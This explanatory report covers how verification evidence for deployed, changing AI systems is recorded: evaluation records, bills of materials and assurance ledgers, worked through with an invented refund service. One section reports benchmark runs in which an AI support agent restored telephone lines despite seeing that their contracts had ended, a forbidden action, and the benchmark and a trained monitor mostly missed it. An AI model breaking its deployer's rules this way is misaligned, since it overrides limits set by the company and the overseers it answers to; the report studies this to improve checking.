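# Standard formats for documenting verification evidence about AI systems that change

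## What verification evidence is and who relies on it

Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. Verification evidence is the output of that process that other people can examine, such as test results, mathematical proofs, monitoring logs and audit findings. Industry has long verified hardware and software this way. Evidence is harder to produce and record for AI systems that act with little supervision and change after release, because a result from last month may not apply to the current system.

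The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary includes a definition of *verification* from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Because the requirements must be "specified", somebody has to write each one down before it can be verified, precisely enough that a check could detect the system breaking it.

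In an invented example, an online shop handles refunds with three AI agents. A planning agent reads the customer's request and decides what has to happen. A records agent looks up the account and the order. A payments agent, the only one with permission to move money, sends the refund. The shop's one strict rule is that the service must never refund a closed account.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" only for a large language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. The refund service is a multi-agent system because the payments agent acts on what the records agent reports. It resembles the customer-facing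 systems that companies described to Reid and colleagues in mid-2026, in which one agent passes a query to a specialist in a single hand-off and often only one agent is active at a time.

A claim is a statement about the system that evidence is meant to support, such as "The service never refunds a closed account." A log of 2,000 simulated requests on closed accounts, none of which led to a payment, is evidence for that claim. Even good evidence usually covers less than the claim it supports. In this example, the claim covers every request the service will ever receive, but only 2,000 were simulated.

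### Verification, validation and capability evaluation

People often confuse verification with validation, which checks whether the requirements were the right ones. NIST's *validation* entry ties the word to the requirements of a specific intended use, and in another version to the "true needs and expectations" of the people with a stake in the system. Suppose a customer closes her account on Monday and returns a faulty kettle on Tuesday. The shop may well owe her the money. A service that refuses her has followed its rule, so it passes verification, but it has failed to do what the shop wanted a refund service for. Further testing against the rule would not reveal this. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, validation requires knowledge of the use, the context and the organisation, whereas a supplier can verify a system against a client's specification without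 knowing much about the client.

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes capability evaluations as tests of a model's performance on certain tasks. For the refund service, such a test might measure the share of 500 varied requests that the agents resolve correctly. A score of 98 percent would be impressive, but all ten failures could be refunds to closed accounts. The score can still be evidence for a claim if the evaluators specify which one. The Network advises them to define precisely, and in advance, what they are measuring, because that definition limits what anyone can conclude from the result.

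These terms are less settled than the glossary suggests. In its outline for a standard, NIST treats evaluation as the broad category, verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as one method among several. The standard was still an outline when NIST updated its project page at the end of July 2026. A week later, in its draft method for assembling tests of AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define all four terms.

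### Why autonomous systems strain verification

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest short statement of the difficulty. It presents the consensus view of a working group of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, an engineers' association, on what research is needed. The group's members come from industry, universities and government. The paper reports no experiments and deliberately leaves out evidence collection and certification, so it is a stronger source on the problem than on formats.

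Leahy and colleagues call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention, in complex and unpredictable surroundings. It need not be intelligent. A robot on an assembly line may work alone and even cleverly, but they call it automated rather than autonomous because the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do. The refund service has all three features of autonomy to a modest degree, if only because customers can write anything in a request.

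Engineers can verify a system in roughly three ways. They can prove mathematically that it meets a requirement. If the system is too complex for that, they can prove that a simplified model of it meets the requirement. They can also run many tests in simulation. Results from a model or simulation are reliable only to the extent that it matches the real system and its setting, and for autonomous systems nobody can be sure that it does. The setting may differ in ways the designers did not foresee and so could not model, it may change over time, and the system's own actions may change it.

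*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), the report of a workshop of 30 specialists, describes how researchers checked a robotic arm for grasping space debris against 20 requirements, using proof, simulation and a physical testbed. Monitoring software caught the faults that the researchers injected, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

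Real-world testing is slow and exposes people to an unverified system. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. A hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 1,000 days to log a million hours. Engineers of conventional systems therefore break such a target down into reliability figures for the sensors, the actuators and the control system, which they can check separately. The working group thinks research is needed to determine whether this method will work for systems that interpret scenes and make plans. Carmakers also narrow the problem by stating the roads, weather and hours for which they designed a driving system, but there is not yet an equally clear way to do this for home robots.

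Some requirements are hard to check because of how people phrase them. "Treat customers fairly" is a reasonable thing to ask of a refund service, but no tester could say when the service had violated it. Designers used to deal with legal and ethical expectations themselves, before release. Leahy and colleagues argue that once a system makes its own decisions, someone has to translate those expectations into behaviour that can be tested or proved. "Never refund a closed account" is one such translation, though the kettle example shows that a translation can lose part of the original meaning.

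Learned components add a different problem, because a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data and nobody can read it the way a programmer reads a rule in ordinary code. Farrell and colleagues describe a trade-off between rule-based designs, which are often easier to verify, and learned ones, which typically scale better. NIST acknowledges in its outline that formal verification, meaning mathematical proof, is not generally achievable for large models, and that evaluators will often have to report likelihoods.

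The usual way to manage complexity, checking the parts and then how they fit together, also works less well. Reid and colleagues hold that failures in multi-agent systems do not break down into failures of individual agents. In the refund service, for example, the records agent correctly reports at 10:00 that an account is open. The customer closes it at 10:01. At 10:02 the payments agent correctly carries out the refund that the planning agent approved. Every agent has done its job, but the service has refunded a closed account. Separate test reports on the three agents could all be accurate without revealing this failure.

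AI systems can also change after release. Some keep learning, so the system in use drifts away from the one the engineers checked. The refund service can have the same problem without learning if the model's supplier issues an update, the shop rewords a prompt, or the accounts database acquires a new status, "suspended", that no test included. Leahy and colleagues would like an autonomous system to work out how far such changes have weakened its original verification and to warn its users. More ambitiously, it might rerun the tests. They add that the part of the system that does the verifying would then need to be verified too.

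### Who needs the evidence

In 2024, Leahy and colleagues expected verification evidence to have many readers besides developers, so it can't be kept in whatever form suits developers alone. Their list covers the people who develop, deploy and maintain a system; investors, regulators, certification agencies and insurers; and the users and bystanders directly affected by the system's actions or inaction. They also expected autonomous systems to use the evidence soon, when deciding whether and how to deal with one another. By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues reported that consumers' own agents were starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. A customer's agent might ask a shop for a refund, for example, and it would need evidence that software can read.

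These parties want different things from the same verification evidence. A developer at the shop wants the transcript of the request that went wrong. An insurer wants to know how often that happens and what it costs, while the customer mostly wants to know whether the service will treat her correctly. NIST observes in its outline that no one party has all the knowledge: a model's developer understands the model but may not know how resellers and their clients will use it, and the end user, who does know how it is used, lacks the technical insight.

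Leahy and colleagues conclude that no single presentation can suit everybody. They welcome the move from certifying systems against all-purpose standards to using assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking a claim about a particular system to its evidence. They also call for presenting the same argument in several forms, each fitted to an audience. They do not specify these forms, noting only that a user may want insight into a system's behaviour without a developer's level of detail. Researchers can find out whether a given form succeeds by testing what readers understand.

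### Four demands on any format

A record of verification evidence must therefore meet four demands, and it can mislead readers if it fails any one of them. It must state what the check showed, because evidence supports a claim only as far as the check went. It must identify the system that was checked, because an AI service consists of many components that different parties control. It must give readers a way to tell whether the result still holds, because systems and their surroundings change. It must also use terms that its particular reader can use, because readers range from engineers to bystanders. A forged record could meet all four demands, so readers need separate grounds for believing that a record is genuine.

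Suppose a company testing automated cars publishes last month's disengagements, the occasions on which a human driver had to take over, for a named software version. The reader knows which system the report covers, and the figures are recent and easy to understand. But *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that even an accurate count may not measure safety unless someone has established how the two are related. The count might be low because the cars drove on easier roads, so the report becomes misleading if it implies that a low count means the car is safe.

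Sound evidence can also describe the wrong system. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computing products, evaluators compare a device with a set of documents describing it. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of how these evaluations fail, identifies one weakness in this process, which is that the two can stop matching wherever different people or companies maintain the device and the documents. A buyer may then have a clear, recent report on a product that differs from the one they received.

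The same mistake is easy to make with AI documentation. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers only datasets and models. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even the filters that check its output. It leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practice there is less mature. That limit is defensible for a standard, but the shop's customers deal with a deployment, which includes the models and their prompts, policies, tools, permissions and environment. Even with excellent documentation of the language model, no one could tell whether the payments agent can send money without consulting the records agent.

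The Common Criteria also provide an example of expired evidence. *SoK* describes how products and their environments keep changing after certification while the certificate stays the same. The certificate matched the product when it was issued and stated the evaluators' findings in terms the buyer understood. It may still be true of the version they examined, but a buyer who has since installed a year of security patches cannot tell whether it applies to the version now running. A date on the certificate helps only a little, because one patch may matter more than a year of use without changes. The buyer needs to know which changes would put the result in doubt.

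The refund service also illustrates the demand about terms. Suppose the shop sends its insurer a computer-checked proof that the payments code never issues a refund when it receives the status "closed". The file states the exact theorem, identifies the deployment down to the version of every component, and lists the changes that would void the result. The insurer's underwriter cannot read it. She needs a sentence or two explaining that the proof rules out one kind of error, and that the service could still refund a closed account if the records agent reported the wrong status. Calling the service "mathematically proven safe" would be easy for her to understand, but false. Amironesei and Dunietz recognise a similar tension when they list informativeness and comprehensibility among the desirable qualities of a document that writers may have to trade against each other.

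## What a single evidence record must contain

In 2023, Meta's language model LLaMA 65B had two different scores on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. It scored 63.7 percent with HELM, test software from Stanford University, and 48.8 percent with the LM Evaluation Harness, test software from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. The fullest account of the discrepancy is *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, whose public ranking of models displayed the lower score.

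Both programs sent the model nearly the same text but scored its output differently. HELM had the model produce its next word and gave a point only for the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability the model assigned to each full answer, including both letter and wording, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. The original MMLU code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D, and gave a score of 63.6. If a model assigned "Zygote" a higher probability than any of the letters, it would get no point from HELM but could still get one from the original code.

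The software also changed which model scored higher. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA 65B with EleutherAI's harness (52.7 to 48.8) but lost to it with HELM (57.1 to 63.7). Adding a constant to one set of scores would not reconcile them, because some weaker models did better with the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, scored 33.3 with the harness and 25.6 with HELM. Neither LLaMA score is a mistake, but Hugging Face points out that someone who had retrained the model perfectly, measured 48.8 and compared it with the published score would probably conclude that the training had gone wrong.

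### What each field is for

An evidence record keeps each result together with the facts a reader needs to interpret it. Model cards, proposed in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models, include scores, but Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) object in *Eval Factsheets* that the cards offer no structured way to document how those scores were obtained.

A record has to identify the system tested, and a model's name is rarely enough. For an AI agent, the record should also name the program that runs the model, because the same model can score very differently in different programs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) compares published results for agents on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8 percent in Claude Code and 42.2 percent in CORE-Agent, a difference of 35.6 points. The older Opus 4.1 scored lower in Claude Code (42.2 percent)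 than in CORE-Agent (51.1 percent).

Readers need to know who ran a test to interpret its score, because a developer has reasons to publish its best run and an outside laboratory may not know how to set the model up well. Batzner and colleagues also distinguish results obtained by running a test from results copied from a paper or leaderboard, since the copy may leave out the settings.

Method and settings include the test software and its version, the prompts, any worked examples in them, and values such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The version matters because volunteers rewrote the MMLU part of EleutherAI's harness after the LLaMA episode to match the original code, so "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" could now mean either of two tests. Hugging Face avoided the ambiguity by publishing a commit hash for each program, which identifies one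 exact state of its code.

The record must define the metric and state whether higher or lower is better. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures toxic output and poor if it measures the share of programming tasks solved. Even a named metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 for Llama-2-7B from one program and 8.79 from another, on the same text and with the same total error. The first program divided that error by the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the second divided it by the number of words.

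A reader cannot tell a small test from a large one without a statement of uncertainty. A 98 percent success rate on refund requests could mean 49 out of 50 or 490 out of 500. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the smaller test is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent, while the larger one puts the rate above 96 percent.

Case-by-case outputs are the bulkiest part of a record and the easiest to leave out, but some errors can't be found without them. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the results with the official ones, case by case. On one benchmark, both runs had the same 1,000 identification numbers, but none of the examples were the same, because a newer version of a data-handling library had reordered the rows before HELM drew its sample. On another, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all blank and scored zero,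 because each answer began with a line break and the test settings cut the text at the first line break.

The refund service could fail in the same way. If its payments agent had been offline during the test, the log would contain 2,000 requests on closed accounts and no payments, just as it would if the service had refused them all. A reader could tell the two cases apart only by checking the individual transcripts.

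### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* is the most developed attempt at a common format for such records. It consists of a schema (a fixed list of fields with rules for filling them in) and a public database of records that follow the schema. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 incompatible reporting formats.

Each record describes one run of an evaluation and has five blocks. The source block records who produced the result, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result came from running the evaluation or from a document. The model block identifies the model and whether the tester accessed it through a company's online service or with local software. The configuration block holds temperature and similar settings. The results block has an entry for each metric, with its direction, range and uncertainty.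 The fifth block, which is optional, is a separate file with one line per test case, including every tool call if the system is an agent.

Batzner and colleagues deliberately accept partial records. They make few fields compulsory because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. Contributors who do not know the temperature should explicitly mark it as missing rather than assume a default. As a result, the database is large, but its records lack detail. The service or platform that ran the model is unknown in more than 98 percent of rows. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23 percent of rows include a temperature.

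The schema's requirements are reasonable for researchers studying how the field reports its work, but they are too lenient for verification. The schema requires the time the record was created but makes the time of the test optional, which is a particular problem for systems that change. A company using the format for its own evidence would need more compulsory fields, and the test date should be among the first to add.

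Most contributors never fill in the fields by hand. Instead, converters translate the logs of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's test software), and volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. A converter cannot recover what nobody logged, and it can introduce errors. When the converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numeric score for a test case, it enters a zero and marks the answer wrong. A reader of the resulting file cannot tell whether the model answered incorrectly or the score was missing. The schema otherwise avoids silent defaults of this kind.

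Nobody may edit a record once the project has accepted it, because other people's analyses may depend on it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a short reason. Batzner and colleagues proposed these procedures before any dispute had tested them. In their LLaMA example, both scores enter the database as valid records. Each record lists the test software used, so anyone comparing the scores can see why they might differ. If a third score arrived without that information, the project would accept it with a warning.

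The format fits the refund service imperfectly because each record describes one model, and the service's three agents may each run on a different one. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format only partly supports multi-agent settings.

### Cards and factsheets

Eval Factsheets (Bordes et al., 2025) documents a test through 27 questions about who made it and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it assigns scores and how far to trust them. The shop could write one factsheet for its closed-account test and link to it from every later record, instead of explaining the test each time.

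An EvalCard summarises what is known about one model. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) aim to make evaluation reports reproducible, accessible and accountable. Their preliminary card lists the languages and media tested, the results on abilities and safety, and any risk assessment by outsiders. They filled in three cards from public documents, but much of the information they needed was missing. They found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 but could not establish the metric for any of them. They found no safety results for either the Gemini model or Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base.

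The cards also show how a format can make missing information look like a finding. Each score goes either in a column for "zero-shot" prompts, which contain no worked examples, or in a column for alternatives. When Dhar and colleagues could not tell which kind of prompt a developer had used, they put the score in the alternatives column. Someone who sees only the finished card will assume that the prompts were not zero-shot. An "unknown" option would have prevented this.

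### What counts as the same system

To use a record, readers have to know whether it describes the system in front of them. The system's name is not enough to establish this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that combines the Every Eval Ever database with descriptions of benchmarks and flags missing information. The tool had to handle a single model appearing as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Of these, "gpt-4-0613" is a fixed version, while "gpt-4" is an alias that the supplier can point at a newer version at any time.

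Their software matches such variants to a common identifier and groups a model with its quantised copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. This is sensible for a survey of the field, but a company verifying its own service should record them separately, because a compressed copy may answer differently and an alias may have pointed to a different model on the day of the test. Names can also be too broad. Reuel and colleagues list two organisations' scores for "Llama 3.2" on the same benchmark, 20.9 and 61.8 percent. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the organisations may have tested different models.

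Copies of a model with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can still behave differently because different companies can host them with different software and settings. Pythia's blank answers appear to have come from a run through the hosting company Together AI, while the later run on a local machine produced text.

Agent systems have parts that are absent when a model is tested alone. Suppose the shop lets the planning agent send money directly, to speed up small refunds. Every model and prompt stays the same, but refunds no longer have to pass through the payments agent, so an old test of that route offers little reassurance. Rewording a prompt or connecting a new database can have effects just as large.

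Under a strict definition, two deployments count as the same system in a record only if they match in everything that could change the result, including models, prompts, policies, tools, permissions, memory and environment. Memory makes this definition hard to apply literally. If the agents remember past customers, the service changes slightly after every request, so no two test cases involve the same system. To address this, the tester can record the memory's starting state and restore it before each case. The result then applies to a service in that state, and a reader can ask how far the live service has moved from it.

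A looser alternative would treat two systems as the same if they behave alike. In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) point out that two agents with the same claimed abilities can still behave differently because of randomness, changes in the underlying models or different hardware. They would like to settle such questions with tests that anyone can rerun. But two services that agree on 2,000 closed accounts might disagree on the next one. Matching behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that two systems are the same than knowing that their parts are identical.

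### Manifests and bills of materials

The software industry already lists a system's parts in a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of components with their suppliers, versions and dependencies. The two main standards are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX (2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as ordinary software. The current edition of CycloneDX, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers online services and machine learning models. CycloneDX can also list configurations as components, and the *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* from OWASP, the security non-profit behind the format, has a part on prompt templates. Together, these entries could describe much of the refund service.

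Both standards were developed for other tasks, such as tracking licences and security flaws, which affects what they require. SPDX's *AI* profile, for example, requires every AI package to have exactly one concluded licence. That helps a lawyer, but not a tester who wants to know what the payments agent may do.

CycloneDX comes closer to recording evidence because it has a place for a model card with performance figures. However, only a machine learning model may have a model card, according to erlef's *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.ModelCard*, the documentation of a software library for the format. A result about the whole refund service would have to go elsewhere, perhaps among the claims and supporting evidence that Ecma International also allows for.

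A record can refer to a bill of materials instead of repeating it, but the bill's serial number identifies only the document, not the system it describes. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* recommends a unique serial number for every bill generated, even if the contents have not changed. Two bills with different numbers may therefore describe identical systems, and the only way to find out is to compare their contents.

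AgentHub is a prototype registry where people and other agents can choose agents. Each agent version has a manifest, a file listing its abilities, its permissions, the components it depends on, the protocols and addresses for reaching it, and the kinds of evidence a user should expect. The required fields that Pautsch and colleagues list do not include memory. Test results go in separate evidence records. Each record belongs to a single agent version and contains the digest of that version's manifest (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents), the method, the inputs and settings, the outputs and, optionally, signed statements from other parties.

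Binding evidence to a version keeps people from mistaking old test results for results on a changed system. If the shop gave the payments agent a new permission, it would have to publish a new manifest, and the old results would stay with the old version. The idea is sound, but there is little evidence for it. The only experiment that Pautsch and colleagues report is about search, using eight agents and 24 queries, and it does not test whether evidence records help anyone.

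### A hosted model that changes without notice

Suppose the shop's model supplier replaces the model behind an alias without telling anyone. Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a podcast episode about leaderboards, mentions that models offered through online services change over time and may return different scores. Under the strict definition, the shop now has a different system, but its paperwork is unchanged. The bill of materials still lists the same alias, and the manifest still has the same digest because the digest covers the agent's description, not the model it connects to.

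The definition gives the right answer here, but the shop cannot apply it. It can partly address this by requesting a dated version wherever the supplier offers one, and by logging the model name returned with each answer, which is sometimes more specific than the name in the request. Every Eval Ever's converter for Inspect uses the returned name, and can replace "gpt-4o-mini" with "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". Both measures still rely on the supplier to label its models honestly.

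The shop can also rerun a fixed set of cases every morning and look for changes, though some variation is normal. In the HELM reruns, one benchmark used a high temperature, and the old and new scores agreed in only about 92 percent of cases for all three models. Batzner and colleagues attribute this mainly to chance. An alarm that went off at every disagreement would be useless, so the shop first has to measure how much its results vary when it has no reason to suspect a change.

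The record for a hosted model should give its name, its supplier and a period of time, as in "the model that this supplier served under this alias between nine and two on 3 November". This identifies the model less precisely than a version number would, but the shop can vouch for it.

### How complete public records are

Reuel and colleagues used their tool to audit public reporting as of early June 2026. The sample covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. The abstract gives the number of results as 101,843 and the body gives it as 101,955, a difference too small to affect the findings.

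The team grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 48,698 of them (96.5 percent) lacked at least one basic setting that a person would need to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the basic settings were only the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. For agents, they also included the plan and limits of the evaluation, which were missing every time. In the 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' reports contained 16.6 percent of them on average.

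These figures describe only what reached the database. Volunteers copied much of it automatically from leaderboards, so a temperature that a developer published only in a paper's appendix could count as missing. The audit cannot distinguish undisclosed settings from those disclosed only in forms that software could not collect. That difference would matter to someone trying to repeat one test, but it hardly matters to someone comparing thousands.

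The audit also found that documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7 percent complete, or three fields out of 28. The figure is low mainly because most of the fields depend on a description that another program generates from public sources, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, documentation was 93 percent complete for those with a description and 11 percent for the rest. The median is therefore a poor measure of how well creators documented their benchmarks. One field, on whether a benchmark is still in use, was empty because it was introduced with the tool itself.

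Only one party had reported results for 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. Errors in matching names could inflate this share by splitting one benchmark into two. When the team checked 200 benchmark names, its software had matched only 77.4 percent correctly. But the share is so high that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it. Independent repetition is informative when it happens. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5 percent threshold, although the team did not account for chance.

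The sample consists of public scores for language models and leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models. Companies' private records of their deployments could be better or worse.

### A record for the refund service

The invented record below covers the closed-account test. It uses the blocks of Every Eval Ever where they fit and adds entries for the test date, the parts of the deployment, and what nobody checked.

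| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | R-0417, created 4 November 2026 |
| Claim | "The service never refunds a closed account." |
| System | Refund service, release 3.2, with the parts listed in bill of materials 88, version 1 |
| Models | Planning and records agents: supplier's fixed version of 1 September 2026. Payments agent: supplier's alias "standard", with no fixed version on offer |
| Permissions | Only the payments agent can send money |
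| Memory and environment | Memory empty at the start of each case; copy of the accounts database from 1 November; simulated bank |
| Tester | The shop's own quality team; no outside party has repeated the test |
| Time of test | 3 November 2026, 09:00 to 14:00 |
| Method | 2,000 simulated requests, one per account, on accounts that had closed at least a day earlier; test software version 1.6 |
| Settings | Temperature 0; at most 1,000 tokens per answer; one attempt per request |
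| Metric | Payments to closed accounts; lower is better; acceptance condition: none |
| Result | No payments in 1,988 completed cases; 12 cases timed out |
| Uncertainty | True rate below 0.15 percent with 95 percent confidence, for requests of the same kind |
| Case outputs | File of 2,000 transcripts, including all messages between agents and all tool calls |
| Not tested | Accounts that close while a request is in progress; accounts with the status "suspended" |
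| Unknown | Whether the supplier has changed the model behind "standard" since the test |

The result lists the 12 time-outs separately because a request that never finished is not a refusal. The entry on accounts that close during a request matters more, because every account in the test had closed at least a day earlier. The test therefore did not cover accounts that close between the records agent's look-up and the payment.

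If the shop later discovers that 40 of the test accounts were open all along, it should keep the original figures in R-0417, issue a new record for the remaining cases, and mark the old one as superseded. An insurer who relied on the November result could then see what had changed.

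## What a test result can and cannot establish

Record R-0417 shows that the refund service passed the shop's test, with no payments in 1,988 completed cases. If the simulated requests resemble real ones, the record also supports an upper limit on how often the service is likely to refund a closed account, but it cannot establish that this never happens.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) sorts conclusions about language-model agents into four kinds. An exact claim covers every run that a deployment can produce, provided its stated assumptions hold. A suite claim covers only the runs in a named test set. A risk bound gives an upper or lower limit on the probability of a violation, at a stated level of confidence and for a stated distribution of situations. A descriptive claim reports a figure, such as the share of failures that a monitor caught,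 without drawing any further conclusion from it.

The shop could make an exact claim without proving anything about the language models inside the service. It would need a gate, a piece of ordinary code between the payments agent and the bank that looks up each account and refuses the payment if the status is "closed". Money then cannot reach an account with that status, whatever the agents write to one another, provided that every payment goes through the gate and the status cannot change between the look-up and the payment. Otherwise the customer who closes her account at 10:01 can still cause a wrong refund, though this is very unlikely. A gate has a narrower use than a test because it can only refuse, so it could not enforce a rule that the service must email every customer after a refund.

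### The assurance ledger

Huang proposes a ledger that lists requirements alongside the evidence for each. An entry names the deployment, the requirement, the situations in which it applies, and the acceptance condition. R-0417 has no acceptance condition, so nobody can tell whether 1,988 clean cases were enough.

An acceptance condition can require an exact guarantee, or a probability of violation below some limit at a stated confidence. It can also require no violations on a named test set and a minimum number of runs in which the requirement applied. Without that minimum, an agent could pass a test of a rule about closed accounts only because no customer in the test had one.

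The evidence records that feed the ledger resemble R-0417, but they also state the kind of claim, the lineage of the evidence and what the checker could observe. If two runs look identical to a checker and only one breaks a rule, the checker must be wrong about one of them. Someone who reads only the refund service's logs can establish that the service never paid an account the database listed as closed. If the database was a day out of date, they cannot tell from the logs whether a paid account was really open.

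Each entry has one of three statuses. An entry is established if evidence of the right kind, about the right deployment, meets the acceptance condition. It is addressed but not established if the assessor has a suitable method but the evidence is missing, too weak or includes a violation. It is unaddressed if none of the assessor's methods could settle it. More testing may help with an addressed entry, but an unaddressed one needs a new method. The ledger also distinguishes a method that nobody has run yet from one that ran and found nothing, which a blank spreadsheet cell would not.

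Evidence counts only for the deployment it came from, unless someone can argue that it also applies to another. Adding the gate to the refund service creates a new deployment, so R-0417 is not evidence about it. This holds even when a change appears only to make the service safer, because an agent whose payment the gate refuses might try something else, such as issuing store credit. Without such an argument, the shop would have to retest after every reworded prompt, so the rule's practical value depends on how often people can supply one.

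### A study of 456 telecom-support runs

Huang tried the ledger on recordings from a public benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In its telecom part, an AI agent and a simulated customer try to fix a phone problem together, and each controls part of the environment. The recordings cover 456 runs, four for each of 114 tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the agent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the customer, both models from early 2025. In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the telecom test in its index with harder tasks that better separate the leading models. The failure counts therefore illustrate the method but do not show how well current agents perform.

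In one run, the agent looked up a customer's suspended line and read that its contract had ended on 31 January 2025. The phone company's policy forbids restoring a line after the agent has seen that its contract has ended. The customer paid an overdue bill, and the agent restored the line anyway, then later transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark gave the run full marks because it required only the transfer. The agent saw an ended contract in 32 runs and broke the rule in 30 of them. The benchmark passed 22 of those 30.

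Huang then added other checking methods one at a time and counted the runs that at least one method had flagged.

| Method | Runs it flagged | Running total | Runs that no other method flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The rule checker checks the whole log of a run against 20 rules from the company's policy. Its count leaves out a formatting rule, which the agent broke in 452 runs.

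The support check tests whether the agent's own information justified what it did. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty was left. It then sold the customer another gigabyte for $2. This broke no rule, since the agent had checked the usage and the price and had stayed under the limit for a top-up. The agent never broke the rule "check usage before selling data" in the 181 runs where it applied, but that record does not show that the agent took the usage into account when deciding whether to sell.

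The monitor is a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a failing run before it ends. Huang trained it on the benchmark's verdicts, and it largely repeated them. Both flagged the same 161 runs, compared with an expected 93 if their verdicts had been unrelated. The monitor caught none of the 30 forbidden restorations. After retraining on labels for that one rule, it caught 22, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. A company that presented the benchmark score and this monitor as two independent checks would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

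No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. They may still contain failures, because each method finds only the type of failure it looks for.

Huang's figures also imply that 160 of the 225 runs the benchmark passed broke at least one rule other than the formatting rule. However, for four of the rules, which account for 307 of the 540 violations, the checker used information about the customer's fault that the agent never received. Skipping a check the agent couldn't have known was required is different from reading that a contract has ended and ignoring it. The rules are also only one reading of the policy. Huang repeated all the verdicts with a second program and got the same results, but that program used the same reading, so the match rules out coding errors but not mistakes of interpretation.

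In the finished ledger, seven of the 20 rules are established on the test set. The study required a rule to apply in at least one run, a very lenient minimum, but the least-used of the seven applied in 83. The other 13 rules are addressed but not established because each has at least one violation. The rule on ended contracts has a separate entry for a deployment with a gate, where it counts as an exact claim under stated assumptions. Huang replayed the gate's check on the 30 recorded restorations, and it refused all of them. He did not continue running the agent after the refusals, so the ledger has no test evidence about what a gated agent does next.

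Two of the unaddressed entries matter most to a company that wants to use the agent. Nobody measured how likely the agent is to break a rule in real use, and no method could establish whether a contract had actually ended when the record was wrong.

Newer agents still act against the result of a check after seeing it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 model configurations on 65 office tasks, each with its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. More than a quarter of the grading criteria cover things the agent must not do. The best configuration, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2 percent of trials. Allowing one failed criterion per trial roughly doubled the leaders' scores. A reader who sees only "passed" or "failed" therefore needs to know the acceptance condition as much as the name of the model.

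### What zero violations can show

In all 456 telecom runs, the agent never made more than one tool call in a message, as the policy requires. To turn this into a risk bound, suppose that the agent breaks the rule with probability p in each of n independent tests. The probability of seeing no violations is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

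p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 114, the bound is about 2.6 percent. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

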